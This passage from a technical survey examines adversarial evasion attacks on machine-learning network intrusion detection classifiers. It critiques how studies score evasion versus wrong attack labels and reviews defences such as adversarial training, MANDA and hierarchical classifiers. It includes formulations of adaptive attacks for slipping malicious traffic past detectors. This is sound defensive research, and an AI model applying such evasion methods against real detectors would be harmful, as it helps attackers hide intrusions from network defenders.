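A targeted attack causes the classifier to label 50 flows benign, and an untargeted attack causes 60 errors. The other 10 flows can be given the wrong attack name but cannot be labeled benign. Of the 50, 30 can also be given the wrong attack name, so the untargeted attack could produce 10 to 40 wrong attack names, depending on which wrong label it reaches first for those 30.

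If the search were exhaustive, the difference would be a lower limit on confusion in the untargeted run. A2PM searches at random, so this limit is not guaranteed, because the attack may have got some flows classified as benign in the untargeted run and failed to do so in the targeted one. Finding the untargeted run's confusion rate requires counting the labels from that run.

### Collapsing an untargeted test

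Collapsing the results of an untargeted multi-class attack into two classes does not give a reliable evasion rate. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) studied the equivalent problem with images in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They grouped similar classes, for example ships and aeroplanes as vehicles, and counted how often a wrong label stayed within the right group.

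When the CIFAR-10 classes were divided into two groups, untargeted PGD attacks on an ordinary network produced wrong labels that stayed within the correct group 80% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. On CIFAR-100, with 20 groups, the figure was 37%, compared with about 5% by chance. Scoring by group alone would count all of these within-group errors as correct, even where a different perturbation could have moved the image to another group.

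Ma and colleagues aim PGD at each label outside the flow's true group (benign or malicious), one at a time, and stop when an attack succeeds. For a malicious flow, the only such label is "benign", so one targeted attack is enough. Testing for false alarms takes longer because a benign flow could be misclassified as any of the attack classes.

*Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues, 2021) tests FGSM against a two-label and a five-label neural network trained on ten features from Bot-IoT. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the tests mix designs and attack goals. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the largest budget tested, 1.0, which is half the range of a feature rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

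| | No attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 99.6 | 76.8 | 92.7 |
| Five labels | 95.6 | 14.1 | 42.1 |

With two labels, FGSM targeted at the wrong label should produce the same flows as untargeted FGSM. The gap between 76.8% and 92.7% suggests that the targeted run used a different target, perhaps each flow's own label. If so, neither targeted figure measures evasion.

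Part of the gap between 76.8% and 14.1% comes from scoring. Distributed and ordinary floods make up 97.5% of the test flows, and only the five-label network's score can fall when it confuses the two. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that attacks given the wrong name make more work for the people who sort alerts. They also report that the five-label network labelled a large portion of the floods benign, so scoring does not explain the whole gap.

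They warn that the two-label network's recall fell to 56.3% in the targeted run while its accuracy stayed at 92.7%. High accuracy can hide missed attacks on some test sets, but not on this one, because only 107 of its 733,705 flows are benign. A network that detected 56.3% of attacks here would have an accuracy of about 56%. Their program may have counted a label as recalled only if its output exceeded 0.5, which would leave out correct predictions with low scores.

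### Weightless networks on three intrusion datasets

Coutinho and colleagues provide a clearer comparison because they report accuracy and evasion for the same perturbed flows. They used the standard WiSARD and Bloom WiSARD, one of the memory-saving versions, with the Bot-IoT, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 datasets. They trained each model on a binary and a multi-class task.

They perturbed the rescaled features in three ways. One was FGSM, computed on a surrogate neural network with a budget of 0.3. The other two added random noise, limited to 0.3 per feature in one case and to a total Euclidean length of 3 in the other. They averaged the results over 56 configurations of the standard model and 224 of Bloom WiSARD. Evasion here means the share of all malicious flows labelled Normal, and all results are percentages.

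| Dataset | Labels | WiSARD accuracy | WiSARD evasion | Bloom accuracy | Bloom evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | Two | 93.4 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 18.7 |
| Bot-IoT | Many | 32.3 | 1.9 | 39.6 | 1.0 |
| CICIDS2017 | Two | 84.2 | 85.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| CICIDS2017 | Many | 77.8 | 87.0 | 77.3 | 87.6 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Two | 46.0 | 31.5 | 48.5 | 43.3 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Many | 14.3 | 11.6 | 15.7 | 11.0 |

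On CICIDS2017, the two-label WiSARD classified 84% of flows correctly but missed 85% of attacks. Both figures can be true only if malicious flows made up less than 19% of the test set. A model that labelled every flow Normal would therefore have been at least 81% accurate, so 84% is at most a small improvement.

Perturbation raised Bloom WiSARD's multi-class accuracy on CICIDS2017 from 59.5% to 77.3%, even though the classifier labelled 88% of malicious flows Normal. Accuracy probably rose because the perturbations pushed flows of every kind towards Normal, which is the correct label for most of the test set.

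After perturbation, the many-label WiSARD had an accuracy of only 32.3% on Bot-IoT but labelled just 1.9% of malicious flows Normal. Nearly all Bot-IoT flows are malicious, so about 66% of them must have received the wrong attack name. Perturbation did not cause all of these errors, since accuracy was only 87% before it.

For both kinds of WiSARD, the binary models were more accurate than the multi-class models on all three datasets, but the multi-class models were harder to evade on Bot-IoT and UNSW-NB15. On CICIDS2017, the multi-class models were slightly easier to evade.

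### Evasion by attack type and false alarms

The table shows the share of each attack type that the standard multi-class WiSARD labelled Normal. This share varied far more between datasets than between attack types within a dataset.

| Dataset | Least often missed | Most often missed |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | Denial of service, 84% | Bots and web attacks, 91% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Generic, 7% | Denial of service and Analysis, 18% |
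| Bot-IoT | Theft, 0% | Reconnaissance, 4% |

Denial of service was the least missed attack type on CICIDS2017 and one of the two most missed on UNSW-NB15. The miss rate for theft deserves little weight because Bot-IoT has very few theft flows.

Low evasion may only mean that a model flags nearly everything. Coutinho and colleagues report false alarms for each kind of perturbation, averaged over the datasets and tasks. These are the figures for the standard WiSARD.

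| Perturbation | Malicious flows labelled Normal | Normal flows labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47.9% | 55.2% |
| Random, limited by total length | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| Random, limited per feature | 31.5% | 55.7% |

The overall false-alarm rate is therefore about 57%. It must have been much lower on CICIDS2017, where the models recognised few malicious flows and so must have recognised most Normal ones to reach their overall accuracy. The rate there was at most 16% in the binary task and 22% in the multi-class task. For all six combinations of dataset and task to average 57%, the four on Bot-IoT and UNSW-NB15 must average at least 76%.

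The lower evasion of the many-label models on those two datasets is thus weak evidence that extra labels help. A model can miss only 2% of attacks if it also flags most Normal traffic, but no security team could use such a model. Coutinho and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for chance. It was 0.01 for the many-label WiSARD on Bot-IoT.

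These experiments used perturbed inputs that may not correspond to working attacks, because the perturbations could produce impossible flows, such as one with two protocols. Two of the three methods were random noise that did not target any label, so an attacker who targeted the Normal label might evade detection more often.

### Comparisons that are fair

Different questions need different pairs of scores.

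| Question | Models to compare | Scores to compare |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the loss is wrong attack names? | One many-label model on one set of perturbed flows | Exact and collapsed |
| Do more training labels make evasion easier? | Two-label and many-label versions of one algorithm | Two-label and collapsed |
| Which model names attacks better under perturbation? | Two models with the same attack labels | Exact, or costs from an agreed matrix |

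A test of whether training on more classes makes evasion easier should use the same training flows, features and test split for the binary and multi-class classifiers. The attack should aim for a "benign" prediction and adapt to each model separately, with the same limits on each feature and the same number of attempts.

The binary and multi-class models should also have the same false-alarm rate on unperturbed benign traffic. An experimenter can match the rates by summing the multi-class model's attack-class probabilities and raising an alert when the sum exceeds a chosen threshold. The adversarial attack should then try to lower this sum, because lowering only the highest attack-class probability might not prevent the alert.

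Datasets with several levels of labels could be used to separate the effect of the number of classes in training from its effect in scoring. *CICIoT2023* evaluates five machine-learning methods on unperturbed traffic with 2, 8 and 34 classes. A study could train a model at each level, perturb the test flows, and merge the 34-class predictions into 8 and then 2 labels. It would then compare the merged predictions with those of the 8-class and 2-class models.

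Studies also need to state how they treat flows that the model misclassified before the attack. elShehaby and Matrawy count a success only if the model was right about the original flow, while Coutinho and colleagues count every malicious flow labelled Normal. Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 malicious flows benign without any attack, and another 30 after perturbation. Then 50% of all malicious flows evade detection, but the attack succeeded on 30 of the 80 that the model had originally detected, or 37.5%.

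A full confusion matrix, in counts, is the most useful result to publish, both for the classifier before the attack and for each budget and attack goal. Readers could then calculate exact and collapsed scores, misses for each attack type and the total cost under their own cost matrix. Experimenters should include benign flows in the matrix and state whether they perturbed those flows.

The "attack confusion matrix" in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) is a useful addition for targeted attacks. It gives the success rate from each true class to each target class. Each row can sum to more than 100% because the same input may be vulnerable to several targets. For a detector with 15 classes, filling the matrix takes 14 targeted runs per flow. If that is too slow, one run targeting "benign" and one untargeted run would still cover evasion and the most easily reached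 wrong classes.

The best option would be a file that lists each test flow's true label, the classifier's prediction before the attack and its prediction after each attack run. Readers could see which flows can be misclassified as benign, which can only be misclassified as another type of attack, and which were already misclassified before the attack.

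## Defences for classifiers with many attack types

A defence can change how a classifier learns, change how it assigns labels, or add a separate check for perturbed flows. Any of these might stop attacks from passing as benign but still let the classifier mistake one attack type for another. Tests should therefore count evasion and cross-attack confusion separately, but most published tests do not.

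### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look effective only because the attack was designed for a different model. Suppose a company adds a detector that rejects perturbed flows. An attack designed to fool only the classifier may trigger the detector, but an attacker who knows about both can try to fool them together. An attack designed against the complete defended system is called an adaptive attack.

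Let $g(x)$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ the score above which it rejects a flow. An adaptive attacker who wants the classifier $f$ to answer "benign" could search the allowed perturbations $S$ for

$$\min_{\delta \in S} \; L(f(x+\delta), \text{benign}) + \lambda \max(0,\, g(x+\delta) - \tau).$$

The first term falls as the classifier scores the flow as more benign. The second reaches zero once the flow evades the detector, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Replacing "benign" with another attack class tests whether the classifier can be made to mistake one attack for another.

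Some defences have no usable gradient, but an attacker can still train a surrogate of the whole system or search for adversarial inputs using only the labels the system returns.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give perturbed flows their correct labels. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, write the standard objective as

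$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most on each training flow, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average of those losses. In practice, training alternates between running PGD on a small batch of flows and updating the network, so each new batch is perturbed against the updated network. This is slower than ordinary training. In tests by Nasir and colleagues, one pass through the training data took 2.8 minutes instead of 1.2.

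A defence that needs less computation is to perturb the training flows once, add the perturbed copies under their original labels, and retrain. Vitorino and colleagues retrained their tree-based models this way, using A2PM. The copies soon go out of date because they exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have different ones.

With many labels, the choice of wrong label in the inner step also matters. In the earlier example with two web-flooding tools, untargeted FGSM moved a Hulk flow towards GoldenEye and away from Benign. Training on such copies would mostly train the network to distinguish the two tools, and would do little to train it at the benign boundary. A team concerned mainly with evasion could instead perturb each malicious training flow towards Benign. Training on both kinds of copy would address both errors but require more computation.

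### XGBoost with ten classes

Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, trained an XGBoost model on original flows and FGSM-perturbed copies from NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a collection of about 13 million flow records with benign traffic and nine attack types. They report 95.3% accuracy on clean flows and 94.5% on FGSM-perturbed flows, compared with 39.4% on perturbed flows without adversarial training.

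One set of published per-class results is for clean data and another is for the adversarially trained model. The second set is not labelled as coming from clean or perturbed flows, but its overall accuracy of 94.6% fits the figure for perturbed flows. The flows are therefore assumed to be perturbed in the table, which gives recall in per cent.

| Class | Test flows | Clean data | Adversarially trained model |
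|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,080,385 | 98 | 96 |
| Scanning | 900,651 | 98 | 97 |
| Cross-site scripting | 734,987 | 96 | 96 |
| Distributed denial of service | 523,977 | 97 | 97 |
| Password guessing | 298,115 | 92 | 92 |
| Injection | 198,140 | 73 | 72 |
| Denial of service | 196,308 | 92 | 92 |
| Backdoor | 4,878 | 100 | 99 |
| Man in the middle | 2,317 | 30 | 28 |
| Ransomware | 1,007 | 96 | 92 |

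The scores allow a rough estimate of how often the adversarially trained model labelled attacks as benign and how often it confused one attack with another. Its precision on benign traffic was 0.97 and its recall was 0.96, so it labelled about 1.07 million flows benign, of which some 32,000 were attacks. This means about 1.1% of all malicious flows evaded detection. The recall figures imply that about 5.9% of malicious flows received a wrong label of some kind, so nearly 5% received the wrong attack name. Most misclassified attacks therefore still raise an alert. Gurung and colleagues do not publish the labels that the undefended model gave to perturbed flows, so readers cannot tell which kind of error the training reduced more.

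### What a test against FGSM leaves open

FGSM takes a single step, and the model may still fail against PGD or an attack that tries to get traffic classified as "benign". FGSM also needs gradients, and boosted trees have no usable ones. Gurung and colleagues do not explain where their gradients came from or how large the perturbation budget was. If they used a neural network as a surrogate, the 94.5% measures resistance to a transfer attack.

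A more serious problem is that the same method, FGSM, produced both the training copies and the test flows. FGSM moves every feature with a non-zero gradient by exactly $\epsilon$. With a budget of 0.1, a flag that is always 0 or 1 might become 0.1 or 0.9, values that never occur in real traffic. A decision tree can separate 0.1 from 0 with a single threshold at 0.05. The direction of the step also depends on the correct label, so the perturbation may reveal that label. A model that learned these patterns would do well on FGSM inputs but might be no more robust against an attacker who varied the step size.

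There is some evidence that attack methods leave identifiable traces in the flows they perturb. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) describes a classifier trained to identify the method used to perturb each flow. It recognised FGSM with an F1 of 1.00.

The XGBoost result does not come from an adaptive test. HopSkipJump would be a suitable test, since it searches for a class boundary using only the labels a model returns and so needs no gradient. The experimenter would run it directly against the retrained trees, once to cause any wrong label and once to cause the label "benign".

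### Does the training help all attack types equally?

In the results of Gurung and colleagues, recall for the best and worst classes differed by 70 percentage points on clean data and by 71 for the adversarially trained model. Adversarial training evidently did not remove the gap. We cannot tell whether it narrowed the gap that FGSM had opened without per-class scores for the undefended model under the same perturbations.

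The training objective may benefit some classes more than others because it minimises the average loss over flows, and man-in-the-middle flows make up only 0.06% of this test set. If the training data have a similar mix, the model can lower its average loss by becoming more robust on scans and floods but not on the rare classes. Class weights would counter this, but with the same drawbacks as on clean data.

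At least one study found that classifiers became worse at identifying one attack type after adversarial training. In the experiment on industrial networks described earlier, two of the three neural networks then labelled every port scan as a TCP flood. The scans still raised alerts, so a score that counted only evasion would not have shown the change.

Adversarial training also protects against some perturbation methods better than others. Alatawi retrained 15 kinds of model on examples from eight methods, and the average evasion rate fell to 5% for PGD and 3% for FGSM. It was still 44% for ZOO, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, and 39% for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, even though the training data included examples from both.

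### Regularising each layer

Nasir and colleagues add several terms to the adversarial training loss of a small neural network with two labels. One term measures how far a perturbation shifts each hidden layer's outputs, relative to their usual size, and multiplies that shift by a weight learned for that layer. The weights are meant to penalise shifts most in the most sensitive layers. The table gives percentage accuracy on UNSW-NB15 with a perturbation budget of 0.3 standard deviations.

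| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| Adversarial, with layer-wise terms | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

The additions raised accuracy under attack by four to five points, but only to about a third. Picking one of the network's two labels at random would be right half the time, so the additions give little protection at this budget.

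The layer-wise term may not be responsible for the improvement. Its learned weights started at 1 and ended near −19, so by the end of training the term rewarded the larger shifts it was meant to penalise. The shifts still shrank, perhaps because another term in the loss penalises changes in the last hidden layer.

FGSM and PGD had full access to the defended network, which makes this a harder test than most. For a defence that consists only of retraining, a strong white-box attack on the retrained model is close to a full adaptive test. But PGD was weak here. Its ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, while FGSM moved it by the full 0.3. Both adversarially trained networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, a sign that PGD had not found the worst perturbations. The true robust accuracy is probably below 31.5%.

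### A coarse decision followed by a finer one

A hierarchical classifier first chooses a broad group, such as denial of service, and then chooses among the members of that group. McCarthy and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each of these choices, so each network chose among roughly two to five options instead of 25 labels. They hoped that fewer options would make each decision harder to overturn, citing Qian and colleagues' finding that classifiers with fewer output classes are more robust.

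One study tried seven ways of grouping the classes into hierarchies. One followed the structure of the dataset, one came from the researchers' knowledge of the attacks, and five came from clustering algorithms that group classes with similar features. With JSMA perturbations, the hierarchies had an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.33 for the flat network. They also scored slightly higher on clean traffic.

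These two averages use different scoring rules. The flat network's score is an ordinary macro-averaged F1, which gives no credit for a wrong label. The hierarchies' score is a hierarchical F1, which compares two sets for each flow $i$: the predicted label together with its group, $P_i$, and the true label together with its group, $T_i$. Hierarchical precision and recall are

$$hP = \frac{\sum_i |P_i \cap T_i|}{\sum_i |P_i|}, \qquad hR = \frac{\sum_i |P_i \cap T_i|}{\sum_i |T_i|}.$$

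If the model labels a Hulk flow "GoldenEye", the predicted set is {denial of service, GoldenEye} and the true set is {denial of service, Hulk}. The sets share one of their two members, so the prediction gets half credit.

Partial credit alone could produce a large gain. Suppose a flat network classifies 33 of 100 perturbed flows correctly and assigns another 56 to the wrong class within the right group. Its ordinary accuracy is 0.33, but its hierarchical F1 for the same predictions is 0.61, because the 56 flows earn half credit and add 0.28. For this to explain the whole difference, about 84% of the flat network's errors would have to fall within the right group.

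One result suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. Single-linkage clustering put many classes into one large group, which should earn the most partial credit, but McCarthy and colleagues report that it did not gain the full benefit of a hierarchy. They could settle the question by also scoring the flat network's predictions with hierarchical F1.

Giving half credit for confusing two flooding tools is reasonable. But if a clustering algorithm groups benign traffic with some attacks, a missed attack could also earn half credit, which is misleading. The average of 0.61 therefore does not show how many attacks evaded detection.

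The attack in this comparison may also have been milder than the one that produced the earlier per-class counts. From those counts, the flat network's macro-averaged F1 is at most about 0.14, less than half of the 0.33 reported here.

### Attacking a hierarchy

McCarthy and colleagues generated their perturbations on a flat surrogate and then tested them on the hierarchies, so part of the improvement may come from the mismatch between the two designs. They discuss attacks that take the hierarchy into account but did not run any.

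An adaptive attacker would build a hierarchical surrogate. If benign traffic has its own group, the attacker needs to fool only the first network. Flows that it labels benign never reach the finer networks that distinguish attack types, so those networks give no protection against evasion.

As in the two-stage systems described earlier, a later network cannot correct the first one's mistakes. If the first network sends a password-guessing flow to the web-attack group, the flow can only be labelled as a type of web attack. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and consider it acceptable in return for better robustness. One remedy would be to multiply the probabilities along each path and choose the most probable path, so that a near-tie at the first network does not rule out the correct label.

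### How MANDA detects perturbed flows

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *MANDA*, leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. It combines two checks.

The first check relies on the manifold of each class, the region of feature space that its flows occupy. A second model estimates which region a flow belongs to by comparing it with known flows nearby. If a flow lies among the floods but the classifier calls it benign, someone may have pushed it just across the classifier's boundary. With $p$ for the manifold model's class probabilities and $q$ for the classifier's, the score is

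$$s_1 = \|p\| + \|q\| - \|p+q\|.$$

This is zero when the two models return the same probabilities. It is about 0.46 if the manifold model gives benign, flood and scan probabilities of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and the classifier gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05).

The second check looks for flows close to a class boundary, where small perturbations tend to leave them. It adds random noise to the flow $N$ times and records the classifier's probabilities $q_i$ each time:

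$$s_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|q_i\| - \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\right\|.$$

The score is zero if the noise never changes the output. It is about 0.29 if the classifier labels half of the noisy copies "benign" and the other half "flood", with full confidence each time. A logistic regression trained on clean and perturbed examples combines the two scores to classify the input as clean or perturbed.

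The MANDA paper reports, as its main result, that the detector caught 98.41% of perturbed flows while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The test used a two-label classifier that separated denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic in NSL-KDD. In the detailed results, the manifold check alone achieved the 98.41% rate, against an iterative form of FGSM. The complete detector caught 95.93% of flows perturbed by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

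Half of the test inputs were perturbed, a higher share than any real network would have. In a sample of 100,000 flows with one in 1,000 perturbed, MANDA would detect about 96 of the 100 perturbed flows and wrongly flag about 5,000 clean ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

### MANDA with many classes

Wang and colleagues also tested the detector with a classifier that has many labels, on CICIDS2017, using only attacks meant to make the classifier output "benign". The table shows the share of clean flows that each method wrongly flagged when it detected 95% of the perturbed flows.

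| Method | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold check alone | 9.1% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Boundary check alone | 82.8% | 82.7% | 18.6% |
| Both (MANDA) | 6.7% | 7.0% | 2.5% |

The boundary check did badly because it used the same amount of noise everywhere. Some classes are far apart and others close together, so noise that is too weak to reveal a perturbed flow near one boundary can push a clean flow across another. The introduction proposes adjusting the noise to the distance between each pair of classes, but the experiments used constant noise, and the discussion leaves the adjustment to future work. The boundary check worked much better with two-label models on the same dataset. Its AUC, the probability that a random perturbed flow scores higher than a random clean one, was between 0.89 and 0.95 under FGSM, compared with 0.66 with many labels.

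MANDA can reduce evasion if the security team treats a rejected flow as an alert, but it does not correct the attack label. The manifold model produces a probability for every class, so its top choice might serve as a replacement label, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often that choice is right. The manifold check could also catch a flood labelled as a scan, since any disagreement between the manifold model and the classifier raises the score, but they did not test that case.

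They ran an adaptive test, but only on the two-label classifier. They made the Carlini-Wagner attack push flows well past the decision boundary, where noise no longer changes the label. As expected, the boundary check's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.90, but the complete detector's AUC stayed above 0.95.

This attack adapts to only one of the two checks. A full adaptive attack would also move the flow towards the region of benign traffic. Wang and colleagues argue that a flow moved that far would lose its malicious properties and no longer count as an adversarial example. That is true of a flood slowed until it is harmless, but doubtful for a port scan, since the scan that Han and colleagues slowed down still found the same open ports. An attacker who can make malicious traffic resemble benign traffic without breaking the attack may get past both checks.

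### Naming the perturbation method

Alatawi presents AR-NIDS, a two-stage system for detecting both attacks and perturbed flows. The first stage, an ensemble of LightGBM models, labels each flow as normal, attack or adversarial. The second stage classifies the flows labelled adversarial by the method that produced them, such as FGSM or PGD.

Alatawi used data from NF-UQ-NIDS, which contains 20 types of network attack, but merged them all into one "attack" label. The experiment can therefore measure evasion but not confusion between attack types. For a perturbed password-guessing flow, a security team would learn that someone had probably used PGD, but not that accounts were at risk.

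On average, AR-NIDS labelled 3% of perturbed attacks as normal. All of these evasions came from ZOO, which succeeded on 27% of flows. For the undefended models, the abstract gives an average of 41%, but the body of the paper gives 56%, which agrees with the published recall figures.

The second stage had an accuracy of 97%, but it is a closed-set classifier, so it would assign a perturbation from any new method to one of the eight methods in its training data. The first stage may have a similar limit, since its "adversarial" class consists entirely of examples from those eight methods.

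Alatawi made every perturbation on an undefended neural network and did not adapt any attack to the LightGBM ensemble. An adaptive attacker would try to make the defended system output "normal" rather than either of the other two labels. Comparing this system's 3% with MANDA's detection rates would mean little, because MANDA was tested against attackers with full access to the classifier.

### Voting, stacking and disagreement

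An ensemble might resist perturbations if its members make different mistakes, but simply combining ordinary models helped very little in Alatawi's tests. Three kinds of ensemble had evasion rates between 52% and 60%, close to the 56% average for single models, and PGD succeeded against them 98% of the time.

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, stack seven binary classifiers and use logistic regression to make the decision from their outputs. If the regression labels a flow benign, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic checks the flow in the same way as Kitsune, the detector that Han and colleagues attacked. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected.

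| System | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked classifiers | 72.42 | 86.05 |
| With autoencoder | 77.80 | 86.23 |
| With adversarial training | 90.29 | 99.78 |
| With both | 92.99 | 99.97 |

Most of the gain in robustness came from adversarial training. The autoencoder can only change a "benign" classification to an alert, so it reduces evasion but causes more false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, an undefended nearest-neighbours model had a higher F1 than the full system on clean and perturbed traffic combined (82.9% against 78.6%). The attacks came from FGSM and a generative network, and neither adapted to the defence.

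Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, consider attackers who repeatedly adjust a flow and observe whether it gets through. The attacks changed only 22 features, mostly related to timing, by at most 20% each, and succeeded up to 35.7% of the time. The researchers propose three defences: voting by an ensemble of models, adversarial training of the ensemble, and a detector for suspicious series of similar queries. They report that these defences restored detection to nearly 100% for most types of malicious traffic.

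This work covers both binary and multi-class detection, but a detection rate measures evasion, not whether the classifier identifies the correct attack type. Query detection is also limited because an attacker who crafts perturbations on a surrogate model may not need to query the target at all.

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) presents a seven-class system that both flags perturbed flows and names the traffic type. Six different models classify each flow. The detector then combines three signals: how uncertain the ensemble is, how much its members disagree, and how far the flow lies from benign training traffic. The system also estimates the kind of perturbation and gives more weight to the models that had performed best against that kind.

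They report that no signal was adequate alone, with AUCs between 0.138 and 0.549, while the complete detector reached 0.942. The signal with an AUC of 0.138 would reach 0.862 if reversed, because perturbed flows usually scored lower than clean ones. The distance from benign traffic has a different weakness, because an unperturbed flood may also be far from benign traffic.

The system identified the traffic type with 96.3% accuracy on clean data and 84.8% overall. It was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than an adversarially trained ensemble. Adversarial training alone made an ordinary ensemble 0.6 points less accurate in this experiment.

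Olukola and Rahimi also tested two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the full design. Accuracy was 94.4% and 4.2% of attacks succeeded, but Olukola and Rahimi tried only those two variants and they claim no guarantee. The result is surprising, because an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as much damage as one who does not. If the 94.4% and the 84.8% come from comparable mixes of traffic, the adaptive attacks were weaker than the ordinary ones, and a better search would probably find more flows that evade detection.
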